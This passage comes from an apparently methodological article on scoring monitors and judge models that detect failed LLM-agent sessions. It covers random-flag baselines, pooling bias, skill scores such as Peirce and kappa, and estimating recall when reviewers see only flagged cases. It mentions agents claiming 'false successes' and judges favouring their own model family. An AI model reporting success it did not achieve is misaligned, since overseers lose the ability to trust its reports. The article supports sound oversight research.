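They applied this to 30 pairs of method and baseline, and six passed. All six involved judges looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, where position is a weak predictor of the error. On grade-school problems, for example, a small Qwen model found the step 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best position rule. None of the methods they ran on agent records passed.

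Several published systems did better. Their weights weren't available, so Naagarajan and Streif used the accuracies reported for Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. Six of ten results were clearly above the best position rule. On one part of the benchmark, a system called RAFFLES was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. But on another part, the best result from the paper that introduced the benchmark was 8.6%, below the 12.1% for always naming the last step. Even after the correction, some of the reported progress in this field is probably real.

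### Random flags at the same rate

Some monitors withhold the agent's answer when they flag it. This reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, even if the monitor chooses at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. The paper ran the same tasks with and without the monitor, and counted withholding an answer as a good decision if the agent had answered wrongly in the unmonitored run.

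With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding a third at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point improvement came from choosing the right answers to withhold. Most of those 4 points came from the tool-error rule, which had a precision of 85%. The number rule had a precision of 24%, well below the base rate of 56%, partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for unsupported figures.

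The monitor was no better than random with three open-weight models. Its precision was between 0.30 and 0.45, while the base rates were between 0.43 and 0.55. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, only 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were correct, compared with 44.7% of answers without a monitor. These figures are weak evidence because the reference labels came from a crude text match, which agreed with human annotators no better than chance in a separate check.

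Gurram also rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with a program that compared each answer with the correct tool results. By these better labels, 100 of the 186 withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with about 130 expected if the monitor had withheld answers at random. The agent does not always answer the same way twice, which may account for part of the shortfall, but the result does not support the claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers.

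Comparing two detectors' recall at the same flag rate is fair only if the base rates are also equal. Advani reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge at the same flag rate. At a flag rate of 10%, the classifier's recall was 72% and the judge's was 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data and nearly half of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them, so the judge's recall could not have come close to 72%.

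The classifier is still well ahead of the judge when each is compared with random flagging on the same set. Half of the classifier's flags were right at a base rate of about 7%, while 58% of the judge's were right at a base rate of about 45%. On tasks it had not been trained on, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best judge, and AUROC does not depend on the base rate. The classifier does seem to be better, but the figure of four to eight times does not measure how much better.

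### Pooling groups with different base rates

Comparing a detector with random flags can still overstate its skill if the test set mixes groups with different base rates. Suppose a product handles 500 sessions of one task type, of which 90% fail, and 500 of another, of which 10% fail. A rule flags every session of the first type and none of the second. It gets 450 hits, 50 misses, 50 false alarms and 450 correct passes, so its recall is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.1. The difference between the two rates, 0.8, would normally indicate a very good detector, and random flags at the same rate would get only 250 hits. But the rule uses only the task type, so it cannot tell a failed session from a sound one within either type.

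Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring Forecast Skill*, described this problem in weather forecasting, where pooling places with different climates can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. M. H. Doolittle made a related complaint about Finley in 1888. Murphy recounts that Doolittle saw no use in averaging the success rates of unlike classes of forecast.

The invented detector's 40 extra hits could have the same origin. Suppose that its 1,000 sessions consist of 500 coding tasks, of which 90% fail, and 500 support tasks, of which 50% fail. A rule that flags every coding session and a random 60% of support sessions would have these expected results:

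| | Sessions | Failures | Flags | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 450 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Support | 500 | 250 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 800 | 600 | 200 |

The totals exactly match those of the invented detector, so a rule that uses only the task type could produce the same recall, precision, false positive rate and F1.

SILENT-Bench has this problem too. The agent failed in 154 of 200 airline runs (77%) and, by subtraction, in 442 of 460 retail runs (96%). A rule that flags every retail run and no airline runs would catch 74% of the failures and wrongly flag 28% of the successes, for an AUROC of 0.73. That is higher than the pooled AUROC for transcript length or step count, and not far below the 0.787 for activations. The separate activation figures for airline (0.783) and retail (0.794) are better evidence than the pooled one because the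 difference between domains cannot explain them.

Pooling can also make a detector look worse. The text signal had an AUROC of 0.694 on airline runs and 0.612 on retail runs, but only 0.551 on all runs together. The activations' AUROC was higher by 0.089 on airline runs, 0.182 on retail runs and 0.236 on the pooled data. Naagarajan and Streif note that the differences within each domain would not remain statistically significant after correcting for all the tests they ran.

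The simplest remedy is to report each group separately. If the evaluator needs a single figure, the random rule should use the detector's flag rate within each group. In the example with failure rates of 90% and 10%, this rule, like the detector, flags all 500 sessions of the first type and none of the second. It gets the same 450 hits, so the detector's apparent gain of 200 hits disappears.

The task type may still be useful. A team that can review only half of its sessions should probably start with the type that fails most often, but it can do this by filtering on task type, without a detector that reads transcripts.

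### Choosing a fair baseline

The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. To test whether a detector uses the content, the baseline should use all the information available without reading it, such as the task type and session length. To decide whether to install the detector, the baseline should be whatever the team would otherwise do, even if that involves some reading. H. H. Clayton similarly argued in 1889 that because everyone knows roughly what the local climate is like, weather forecasts have value only if they succeed more often than a statement of well-known climatic facts would. The equivalent baseline for predicting next month's failure rate is to assume that last month's rate will continue.

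Baselines can be made much stronger than the standard ones. On one part of Who&When, always naming the second step was right 26% of the time, compared with 14% for the best of the standard rules (first, middle and last). It also beat the best result from the paper that introduced the benchmark (25.4%), though RAFFLES and two other specialist systems scored higher. Nobody would have guessed the second step in advance, so it had to be learned from labelled examples. Comparing a method with this rule is a fair test of whether the method does more than learn where the labels fall, but it is a harder standard than a rule chosen in advance.

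The evaluator also has to choose which data to use for the baseline. Clayton objected that Gilbert's method took its tornado frequency from the same period as the forecasts, when a real forecaster would have had only earlier records. Measuring the base rate on the test set gives the trivial rule a similar advantage, though usually a small one if the test set is large. A related problem is choosing the best of several rules on the test data, which Naagarajan and Streif found raised the baseline's accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points across seven test sets, and by 4.6 points at most.

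Session length is a harder case because long tasks may fail more often due to their difficulty, but an agent may also produce a long session because it is failing. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC of the activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679. The lower figure may understate what the detector finds, since some of what was removed could be a real sign of trouble. Even so, counting words is easy, so a detector is worth using only if it adds information beyond the word count.

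Two detectors also can't be compared directly if they were tested on different mixes of blatant and subtle failures, because difficulty affects their scores. Clayton pointed out in 1891 that forecasters succeed more often in settled weather than in changeable weather. The safest approach is to run both detectors, and the trivial rules, on the same sessions. If that is impossible, the evaluator can at least compare sessions of the same task type and similar length.

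Finally, the baseline should include any shortcut that the labels create. Advani identified false successes on τ²-bench partly by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been". The same search would therefore find every false success in his data, but we don't know how many real successes it would also flag. That search would make a natural baseline for a classifier that reads closing messages.

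He also checked for the problem in other ways. Removing the 30 most influential words and phrases barely changed the classifier's AUROC, and a version that never saw the closing message did almost as well (0.924, compared with 0.934). On a second benchmark, AppWorld, he took the labels from a database field and trained the classifier only on lists of the agent's actions, so the labels and inputs shared no text. The AUROC there was 0.95, which makes it unlikely that the classifier had merely learned the labelling phrases.

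## Choosing a skill score

The hypothetical detector found 40 more failures than random flagging at the same rate would have. To compare that gain with one on another test set, an evaluator has to convert it into a score. Weather forecasters, doctors and machine-learning researchers have devised many such scores, and several groups have invented the same one independently. Two scores sometimes rank the same pair of detectors differently, so the choice of score can determine which detector a team installs.

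### The general form and the main scores

A skill score is the share of the possible improvement over a reference that a detector achieves:

skill score = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes it as the gain from using one forecasting system over another, as a proportion of the gain from forecasting perfectly. Skill can be calculated with any score and any reference, so "a skill of 0.2" means little without knowing both.

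Suppose the score is accuracy and the reference is random flagging at the detector's own rate. The invented detector judges 700 of the 1,000 sessions correctly, compared with 620 for random flagging and all 1,000 for a perfect detector. The skill score is therefore (700 − 620)/(1,000 − 620), or 0.21. This is the Heidke skill score, named for Heidke's 1926 paper on storm warnings. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) notes that M. H. Doolittle mentioned the score in 1888 but dismissed it as having no scientific value. For a two-by-two table, the Heidke score equals Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people who label the same items.

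The Peirce skill score divides the same 80 by a different number. A perfect detector would flag exactly 700 sessions, and random flagging at that rate would judge 580 correctly, so perfection is worth 420 more correct judgements than chance. The detector's score is 80/420, or 0.19. The usual formula is simpler:

Peirce skill score = recall − false positive rate = 0.857 − 0.667 = 0.19

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed this score in 1884, in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. Doctors call it Youden's J, after a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden, and some meteorologists call it the true skill statistic. Peirce imagined that an infallible prophet made some of the forecasts and someone ignorant of the future made the rest, and the score is the share made by the prophet. The invented detector performs like one that judges 19% of sessions perfectly and flags 82% of the rest at random.

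The table below gives these and other scores for the invented detector. The letters stand for hits (a), false alarms (b), misses (c) and correct passes (d). The number of hits expected from random flagging is r, here 560. The true negative rate is the share of sound sessions that the detector passes, here 33%.

| Score | Formula | Invented detector | Random flagging at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
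| Peirce, or Youden's J | recall − false positive rate | 0.19 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + true negative rate) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Heidke, or Cohen's kappa | 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Gilbert, or equitable threat score | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | ad / bc | 3 | 1 |
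| Precision gain | (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision) | 0.22 | 0 |
| G-mean squared | recall × true negative rate | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Balanced accuracy is the Peirce score J rescaled to (J + 1) / 2, so the two scores rank detectors in the same order. However, a reader may mistake a balanced accuracy of 0.60 for a decent result, because 0.50 means no skill.

The Gilbert score comes from G. K. Gilbert's 1884 reply to Finley. It adjusts the threat score, which divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses (600/900). Subtracting the 560 expected hits from both the numerator and the denominator gives 40/340. Correct passes affect the result only through the number of expected hits.

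The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels when both are coded as 0 or 1. It is also the geometric mean of the Peirce score and H. H. Clayton's skill score, which swaps the roles of flags and labels in the Peirce score. The Clayton score is the failure rate among flagged sessions minus the rate among passed ones, which here is 75% − 50%, or 0.25.

The odds ratio divides the odds that the detector flags a failed session by the odds that it flags a sound one. The detector flags six failed sessions for each one it misses, and two sound sessions for each one it passes, so the ratio is 3. Yule's Q, which G. U. Yule proposed in 1900, rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1 and is 0.5 here.

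Peter Flach and Meelis Kull's precision gain rescales precision so that the base rate becomes 0 and perfect precision stays at 1. It equals 1 − false positive rate / recall. G-mean is the geometric mean of recall and the true negative rate, so G-mean squared is their product.

### What random flagging can earn

Meteorologists call a score equitable if every random or constant forecast has the same expected value, whatever its flag rate. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains that under any other kind of score, a random forecaster can get a higher expected score by changing how often it says yes, so a forecaster with some skill may rank below one with none. F1 ranks the invented detector (0.80) below flagging everything (0.82), even though the detector has some skill.

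Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, at any base rate.

Maximising F1 can also waste the information that a good detector has. Lipton and colleagues considered detectors with accurate probabilities, meaning that sessions with an estimated 60% chance of failure do fail 60% of the time. Such a detector maximises F1 by flagging every session whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 50%. Suppose that a detector sorts the 1,000 sessions into two halves and correctly estimates that 90% of one half and 50% of the other will fail. It could flag both halves or only the riskier one:

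| | Flag all 1,000 | Flag the riskier 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 700 | 450 |
| False alarms | 300 | 50 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Peirce | 0 | 0.48 |

Tuning this detector for F1 would make it flag every session, so it would no longer distinguish between the two halves. The best threshold for F1 also depends on the other sessions in the batch, so the detector might flag a session one month and pass an identical one the next.

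An even cruder way to raise F1 is to change some passes into flags at random. If the invented detector did this to half of its 200 passes, its F1 would rise from 0.80 to 0.81, while its Peirce score would fall by half. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) showed that cancelling a random share of the flags also reduces the Peirce score, by the same share.

The threat score always rises and falls with F1, so it has the same weakness. Subtracting the hits expected by chance was meant to fix this, and the result became known as the equitable threat score, but Hogan and colleagues found that it isn't equitable. Suppose that two of four sessions failed and a rule flags two at random. One time in six it flags both failed sessions and scores 1, one time in six it flags neither and scores −1/3, and otherwise it scores 0. The average is 0.11, although the rule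 has no skill. The Heidke score gives 1, −1 and 0 in the same cases, so its average is 0.

Hogan and colleagues calculate that the average equitable threat score of random forecasts falls below 0.01 only with more than about 30 samples. This flaw is negligible in a test of 1,000 sessions, but an evaluator who averaged the score over many small groups of sessions would credit random flags with skill. There is little reason to use the equitable threat score instead of the Heidke score, because it equals Heidke / (2 − Heidke) and so ranks detectors in the same order.

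G-mean squared is not equitable even in large samples. Flagging everything scores 0, flagging 80% at random scores 0.16, and flagging by coin flip scores 0.25, close to the invented detector's 0.29. A detector with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 80% has some skill (its Peirce score is 0.16), but its g-mean squared is 0.19, lower than the coin flip's.

The odds ratio and precision gain treat large random samples correctly but have other loopholes. A detector that flags 999 sessions and passes a single, obviously sound one has no misses, so its odds ratio is infinite and its Yule's Q is a perfect 1, although its Peirce score is 0.003. Stephenson answers this kind of objection by pointing out that the standard error also becomes infinite, so a significance test would expose the problem. That helps only if the evaluator reports an interval. The interval for the invented detector's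 odds ratio, by contrast, runs from about 2.2 to 4.1. Precision gain has the opposite loophole, since a detector that flags one blatant failure and nothing else scores 1, so precision gain should never be reported without recall.

### Changing the base rate or swapping the classes

Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a score base-rate independent if it depends only on recall and the false positive rate. They argue that a forecaster has no control over how many events happen, so that number should not affect the assessment of skill. In the table, the invented detector's recall and false positive rate stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

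| Base rate | F1 | Peirce | Heidke | Gilbert | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The Heidke, Gilbert and Matthews scores are lower when failures are very rare or very common. If an agent improved from failing in 70% of sessions to failing in 20%, its monitor's Heidke score would halve, and a team tracking that score might wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse. A change in the Peirce score would point to a real change in the monitor or in the difficulty of the sessions.

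Because the Peirce score doesn't depend on the base rate, an evaluator can also choose the mix of labelled sessions. Stephenson's formula gives the invented detector's score a standard error of 0.03, or a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.25. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the 300 sound sessions, because there are fewer of them, as expected when failures are common, and the detector is less consistent on them. Labelling more sound sessions would therefore narrow the interval faster than labelling more failures.

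The other test is to swap the names of the two classes, so that a sound session becomes the "event" and a pass counts as detecting it. The detector behaves the same, but its F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and its precision gain rises from 0.22 to 0.57. The Peirce, Heidke, Gilbert and Matthews scores, the odds ratio and g-mean squared do not change.

Researchers disagree about how much the swap matters. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats symmetry as a requirement because some teams count "violating" answers as positive and others count "safe" ones. Ferro and Stephenson see no general need for it. They argue that swapping the classes changes recall and the false positive rate, so a score that describes actual performance may reasonably change too. For incident detectors, the failure is the natural positive class, and few readers would be confused about that.

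The swap is still informative because it shows how the detector handles sound sessions. Its F1 on them is 0.40, below the 0.46 that a rule passing every session would score. The detector therefore scores lower than a trivial rule on F1 whichever class is positive, even though it has some skill. Macro-F1 does not depend on which class is called positive, but trivial rules can score anywhere from 0.23 to about 0.50 on this table, so the detector's 0.60 also needs a baseline next to it.

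| Score | Same for all random flagging | Independent of the base rate | Unchanged by a class swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heidke | Yes | No | Yes |
| Matthews | Yes, but undefined if all or no sessions are flagged | No | Yes |
| Gilbert | Only in large samples | No | Yes |
| Odds ratio | Only in large samples | Yes | Yes |
| Precision gain | Only in large samples | Yes | No |
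| G-mean squared | No | Yes | Yes |
| F1, threat score | No | No | No |

### The case for using Peirce alone

Ebert and Milne argue that only the Peirce score is adequate for forecasts of rare and severe events, such as avalanches. They set three constraints, and the case for using the score on common events depends on how many still apply.

The first constraint is that a score must correct for chance, which rules out accuracy. A detector with skill always has a higher F1 than random flagging at the same rate, but the F1 of random flagging is different for every contingency table, so the reader has to work it out each time.

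Ebert and Milne's second constraint is that a skill score should take the events as given and measure how many of them the forecaster got right, as recall and the false positive rate do. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man has made a mistake if his basket doesn't match his shopping list, but the detective has made one if his notes don't match the basket. A forecaster is like the detective, because forecasts have to fit the weather. Precision takes the forecasts as given, so Ebert and Milne reject any score that includes it, such as F1 or the Clayton score.

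Critics call the Heidke score incoherent because it calculates chance from the detector's actual number of flags but assumes that a perfect detector would get every session right. If a detector flags 800 of 1,000 sessions and 700 sessions are failures, it can get at most 900 right.

Their third constraint is that a score should penalise a miss more than a false alarm. The Peirce score deducts 1 divided by the number of events for each miss, and 1 divided by the number of non-events for each false alarm. At a 5% base rate, a miss therefore lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms. In the avalanche data that Ebert and Milne discuss, maximising the Peirce score leads to more warnings than maximising the Heidke score. The forecasting method issues a warning if enough of the most similar past days had avalanches. In the Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest with a threshold of two such days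 and the Heidke score with three. In the Scottish data, the best threshold is three for the Peirce score and five for the Heidke score.

Ebert and Milne think the first two constraints arguably apply to common events as well, but the third is specific to severe events. They acknowledge that the Peirce score's weighting would become a liability if severe events were very common. In the invented table, a false alarm lowers the Peirce score as much as 2.3 misses do. Suppose a rival detector makes the same number of errors on the same sessions, but with 200 misses and 100 false alarms instead of 100 misses and 200 false alarms. Its Peirce score is 0.38, twice the original detector's. The rival separates failed from sound sessions better, but a team that most fears missing a failure may still prefer the original.

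The weighting also affects how a developer would tune a detector. With accurate probabilities, the Peirce score is highest when the detector flags only sessions that are more likely to fail than average. At a 70% base rate, a detector tuned this way would not flag a session with a 65% chance of failure. That is a poor rule for a safety monitor, though the score is still a good measure of whether the monitor can tell failing sessions from the rest.

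The second constraint can also be disputed outside forecasting. A reviewer deciding whether to open a flagged session takes the flag as given and wants to know how likely a failure is. Ebert and Milne separate the quality of a forecast from its value to a user, and would probably count this as a question of value. For common events, the best argument for the Peirce score is probably the practical one that random flagging always scores 0 and the score doesn't change with the base rate.

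### Choosing a judge to compare models

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reach a similar conclusion for a different task. A developer often uses a judge model to estimate how often several models misbehave, and wants to know which model is worst. If x is a model's true failure rate, the share of its answers that the judge flags is:

flag rate = recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

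The difference between two models' flag rates therefore equals the true difference in their failure rates multiplied by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. If the invented detector were the judge and a new model failed in 60% of sessions instead of 70%, the flag rate would fall only from 80% to 78.1%, so a 10-point improvement would look like a 1.9-point one.

In one of their examples, 8.3% of the answers in a labelled set are violations. Judge A has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 15%, while judge B has 57% and 8%. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 to B's 0.49. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

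The simulated models misbehaved between 1% and 50% of the time, so the study doesn't directly cover failures that occur more than half the time. By symmetry, the results for balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and accuracy should also hold between 50% and 99%, but those for F1 may not. The simulation also drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than chance. Real candidate judges are likely to differ from one another more subtly than the simulated ones do.

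A more serious limitation is that J reflects the size of the difference a judge finds between two models, but not how much that difference varies by chance. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, judge A has a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, and judge B has a recall of 20% and no false positives. They prefer A because its J is higher (0.225 against 0.20). Suppose that the two judges compare models with true failure rates of 20% and 25%, using 2,000 answers from each. The models' flag rates differ by 1.1 percentage points with judge A and 1.0 with judge B, but B's rates vary less by chance. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors with A and 1.5 with B, so B is slightly more likely to rank the models correctly.

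When two models have similar failure rates, this ratio of difference to noise is roughly proportional to the judge's Matthews correlation at that base rate. Judge B has the higher Matthews correlation, 0.41 to 0.35. Collot and colleagues did not include this score in their simulation, but it may well be the better guide for small benchmarks if the labelled set has about the same base rate as the models. Noise matters less with very large benchmarks, and J has the advantage of not requiring the base rates to match.

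Both scores assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when a judge favours answers from its own model family, and no score calculated on pooled data would reveal that bias.

### Arguments for kappa, Matthews correlation and F1

Kappa has a clear meaning, which even Ebert and Milne accept. It is the share of errors a detector avoids compared with random flagging at the same rate. On the invented table, random flagging would make 380 errors and the detector makes 300, so it avoids 80 of the 380, or 21%. Kappa also treats the two sets of labels alike, which makes sense when two people label the same sessions and neither is the authority.

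Collot and colleagues object that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This objection seems too strong, since their preferred score also sets random flagging to a fixed value, and human reference labels are often uncertain. Their complaint that kappa depends on the base rate is more convincing, because the invented detector's kappa would fall from 0.21 to 0.03 at a 5% base rate even if its behaviour stayed the same.

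The usual argument for the Matthews correlation is that, because it combines the Peirce and Clayton scores, a detector needs high recall, few false positives, and trustworthy flags and passes to get a high value. That makes it a reasonable summary of how a detector performs on one population. But the Clayton score depends on the base rate, so the Matthews value does not carry over to a population with a different one.

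Defenders of F1 and the threat score point out that correct passes are sometimes hard to count. Ebert and Milne cite Ian Jolliffe, who finds F1 useful when the number of correct passes is unknown, hard to define or so large that it dominates other scores. For example, a reviewer might list every error in a long agent log but couldn't count the errors the agent didn't make. The defence is weaker for whole sessions, because the evaluator can count the sound ones and there are not many of them when failures are common. It also doesn't help when nobody has reviewed the passed sessions, because the misses are then unknown too.

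Meteorologists have also kept using threat scores because, according to Mesinger, the scores emphasise skill in forecasting the event over skill in forecasting its absence. This is sensible for heavy rain on a few days a year. When 70% of sessions fail, however, recognising sound sessions is harder than finding failures. Mesinger (2008) also cites several authors who had warned that forecasting the event more often can raise the threat score without making the forecasts more accurate.

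Some newer scores address the opposite problem, events that are very rare. *The extreme dependency score*, by Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, proposes one for events so rare that most other scores shrink towards zero and make every forecast look useless. Always forecasting the event earns the maximum score of 1, and the paper restricts the score to forecasts that predict the event as often as it occurs. At base rates above 50%, the score's lowest possible value also changes with the base rate. Later versions fix these faults but were also designed for very rare events.

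Any one score also doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms. On the invented sessions, one detector might catch all 700 failures and wrongly flag 243 sound sessions, while another catches only 133 failures but raises no false alarms. Both have a Peirce score of 0.19, yet only the first could safely clear sessions that need no review, and only the second could justify an automatic block. Hogan and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of bias with any skill score, such as the flag rate divided by the base rate (1.14 for the invented detector). Collot and colleagues advise readers to inspect the four cells and the error rate for each class.

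### Matching the score to the purpose

The Peirce score is the best default for showing that a detector can tell failed sessions from sound ones, especially across test sets or months with different base rates. Recall and the false positive rate should appear next to it. Other purposes call for other scores:

| Purpose | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a judge to compare models on a large benchmark | Peirce or balanced accuracy | Error rates for each model |
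| Choose a judge for a small benchmark | Matthews correlation | The base rate of the labelled set |
| Measure agreement between two labellers | Cohen's kappa | How often each labeller says yes |
| Tell reviewers how far to trust a flag | Precision or precision gain | Base rate and recall |
| Score events when non-events cannot be counted | F1 or threat score | The detector's number of flags |
| Set the threshold of a working monitor | A score based on the costs of misses and false alarms | The assumed costs |

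The evaluator should choose the score before seeing the results. The invented detector and the rival with 200 misses and 100 false alarms have the same accuracy, 70%. The invented detector has the higher F1, 0.80 to 0.77, but the rival has higher Peirce, Heidke and Matthews scores. An evaluator who picked the score afterwards could report either detector as the better one.

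## Measuring recall when only flagged cases are reviewed

All the scores so far require a label for every session. Once a detector is running, reviewers usually read only the sessions it flags. They can count hits and false alarms, and so calculate precision, but they can't calculate recall because they don't know how many incidents the detector missed.

Suppose a new detector checks 100,000 sessions and flags 20,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flags, chosen at random, and confirm a failure in 400, so precision is about 80% and the detector has about 16,000 hits. Reviewers haven't read any of the other 80,000 sessions, so recall could be anywhere from about 17%, if all of those sessions contain failures, to 100%, if none do. Reading more flags would barely narrow this range.

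### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Patients with an abnormal test result usually have the definitive examination, and patients with a normal result usually don't. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

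Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's recall is 91% (50 of 55). But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten people, while each biopsy after an abnormal one represents only 1.3. If 5 in 40 of all people with normal scans have cancer, the scan missed about 50 cases and caught about 67, so its recall is 57%. The correction also lowers the false positive rate from 42% to 9%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

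The mistake was common in medicine. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

The same problem arises when researchers build a list of known errors from a detector's own flags. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measures a fact-checking system's recall on 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations. The experts had audited only questions that the system flagged at least once, so a hallucination in any other question could not count as a miss. The paper acknowledges this, and its experts also checked 100 claims that the system had accepted.

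### Reviewing a random sample of passes

To estimate recall, reviewers have to read some of the sessions that the detector passed:

1. List every session from a fixed period and note whether the detector flagged it.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged sessions and another from the passed ones.
3. Mix the two samples and label them without showing reviewers the detector's verdicts, which could influence their own.
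4. Multiply the share of failures in each sample by the number of sessions in that group.
5. Divide the estimated hits by the estimated hits plus the estimated misses.

In the example, suppose that reviewers also read 500 of the 80,000 passed sessions and find a failure in 25.

| | Sessions | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 16,000 |
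| Passed | 80,000 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 425 | 20,000 |

Recall is about 80% (16,000 of 20,000). Ignoring the different sampling rates would give 94% (400 of 425). The same 1,000 reviews also provide the rest of the two-by-two table, which gives a base rate of about 20%, a false positive rate of about 5% (4,000 false alarms among 80,000 sound sessions) and a Peirce skill score of about 0.75.

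With 25 failures in 500 passes, the true failure rate could reasonably be anywhere from 3.4% to 7.3%, which means about 2,700 to 5,800 misses and a recall of about 73% to 85%. Almost all of the sampling error comes from the 25 misses, so reviewers who want to know recall should spend most of their time on passes. If they read 200 flags and 800 passes and found failures at the same rates, the recall interval would shrink from about 12 points to 10 for the same amount of work.

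Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gave similar advice for legal document searches, where a company may have to show that it has found most of the relevant files. He found that spending 20% of the reviews on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest confidence interval for recall in a range of conditions, although it left precision less certain.

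The correction assumes that only the flag influenced a session's chance of review. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several more elaborate methods, but those also make this assumption. If reviewers opened passed sessions because users had complained about them, the sample would contain too many failures and recall would look too low. Choosing which passed sessions to review at random avoids this problem.

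Reviewers can deliberately read a larger share of the suspicious cases that the detector passed, as long as they weight the results. In the cardiology study, experts checked 100 accepted claims. A judge model had disputed 11 of them, but disputed claims made up less than 4% of the accepted claims that the sample represented. The researchers therefore calculated separate miss rates for disputed and undisputed claims and weighted each by the group's real share. Pooling the 100 claims would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

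### Why the method fails for rare events

Suppose the same detector also looks for serious events, and reviewers have confirmed 40 of them among its flags. They find none in the 500 passes they read. With 95% confidence, that rules out a rate of serious events above about 0.6% among the passes, but 0.6% of 80,000 passes is 480 serious events. The detector's recall for serious events could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To show that it is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to read roughly 20,000 passes and find no serious events.

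When misses are few, one case can also change the estimate a lot. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, two missed cancers among the 40 people with normal scans would give a recall of 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. In a study of heart scans with 32 misses, however, recall was 65% and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. Likewise, one more or one fewer failure among the 25 in the agent example would change recall by less than a percentage point.

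Small samples also tend to make recall look better than it is. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%, and reviewers then read a sample of 100 from the 100,000 documents the search left out. About 3% of those 100,000 are relevant, so about one time in twenty the reviewers would find none in their sample and estimate recall at 100%. The average estimate over many samples is 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to read as few of the remaining documents as possible.

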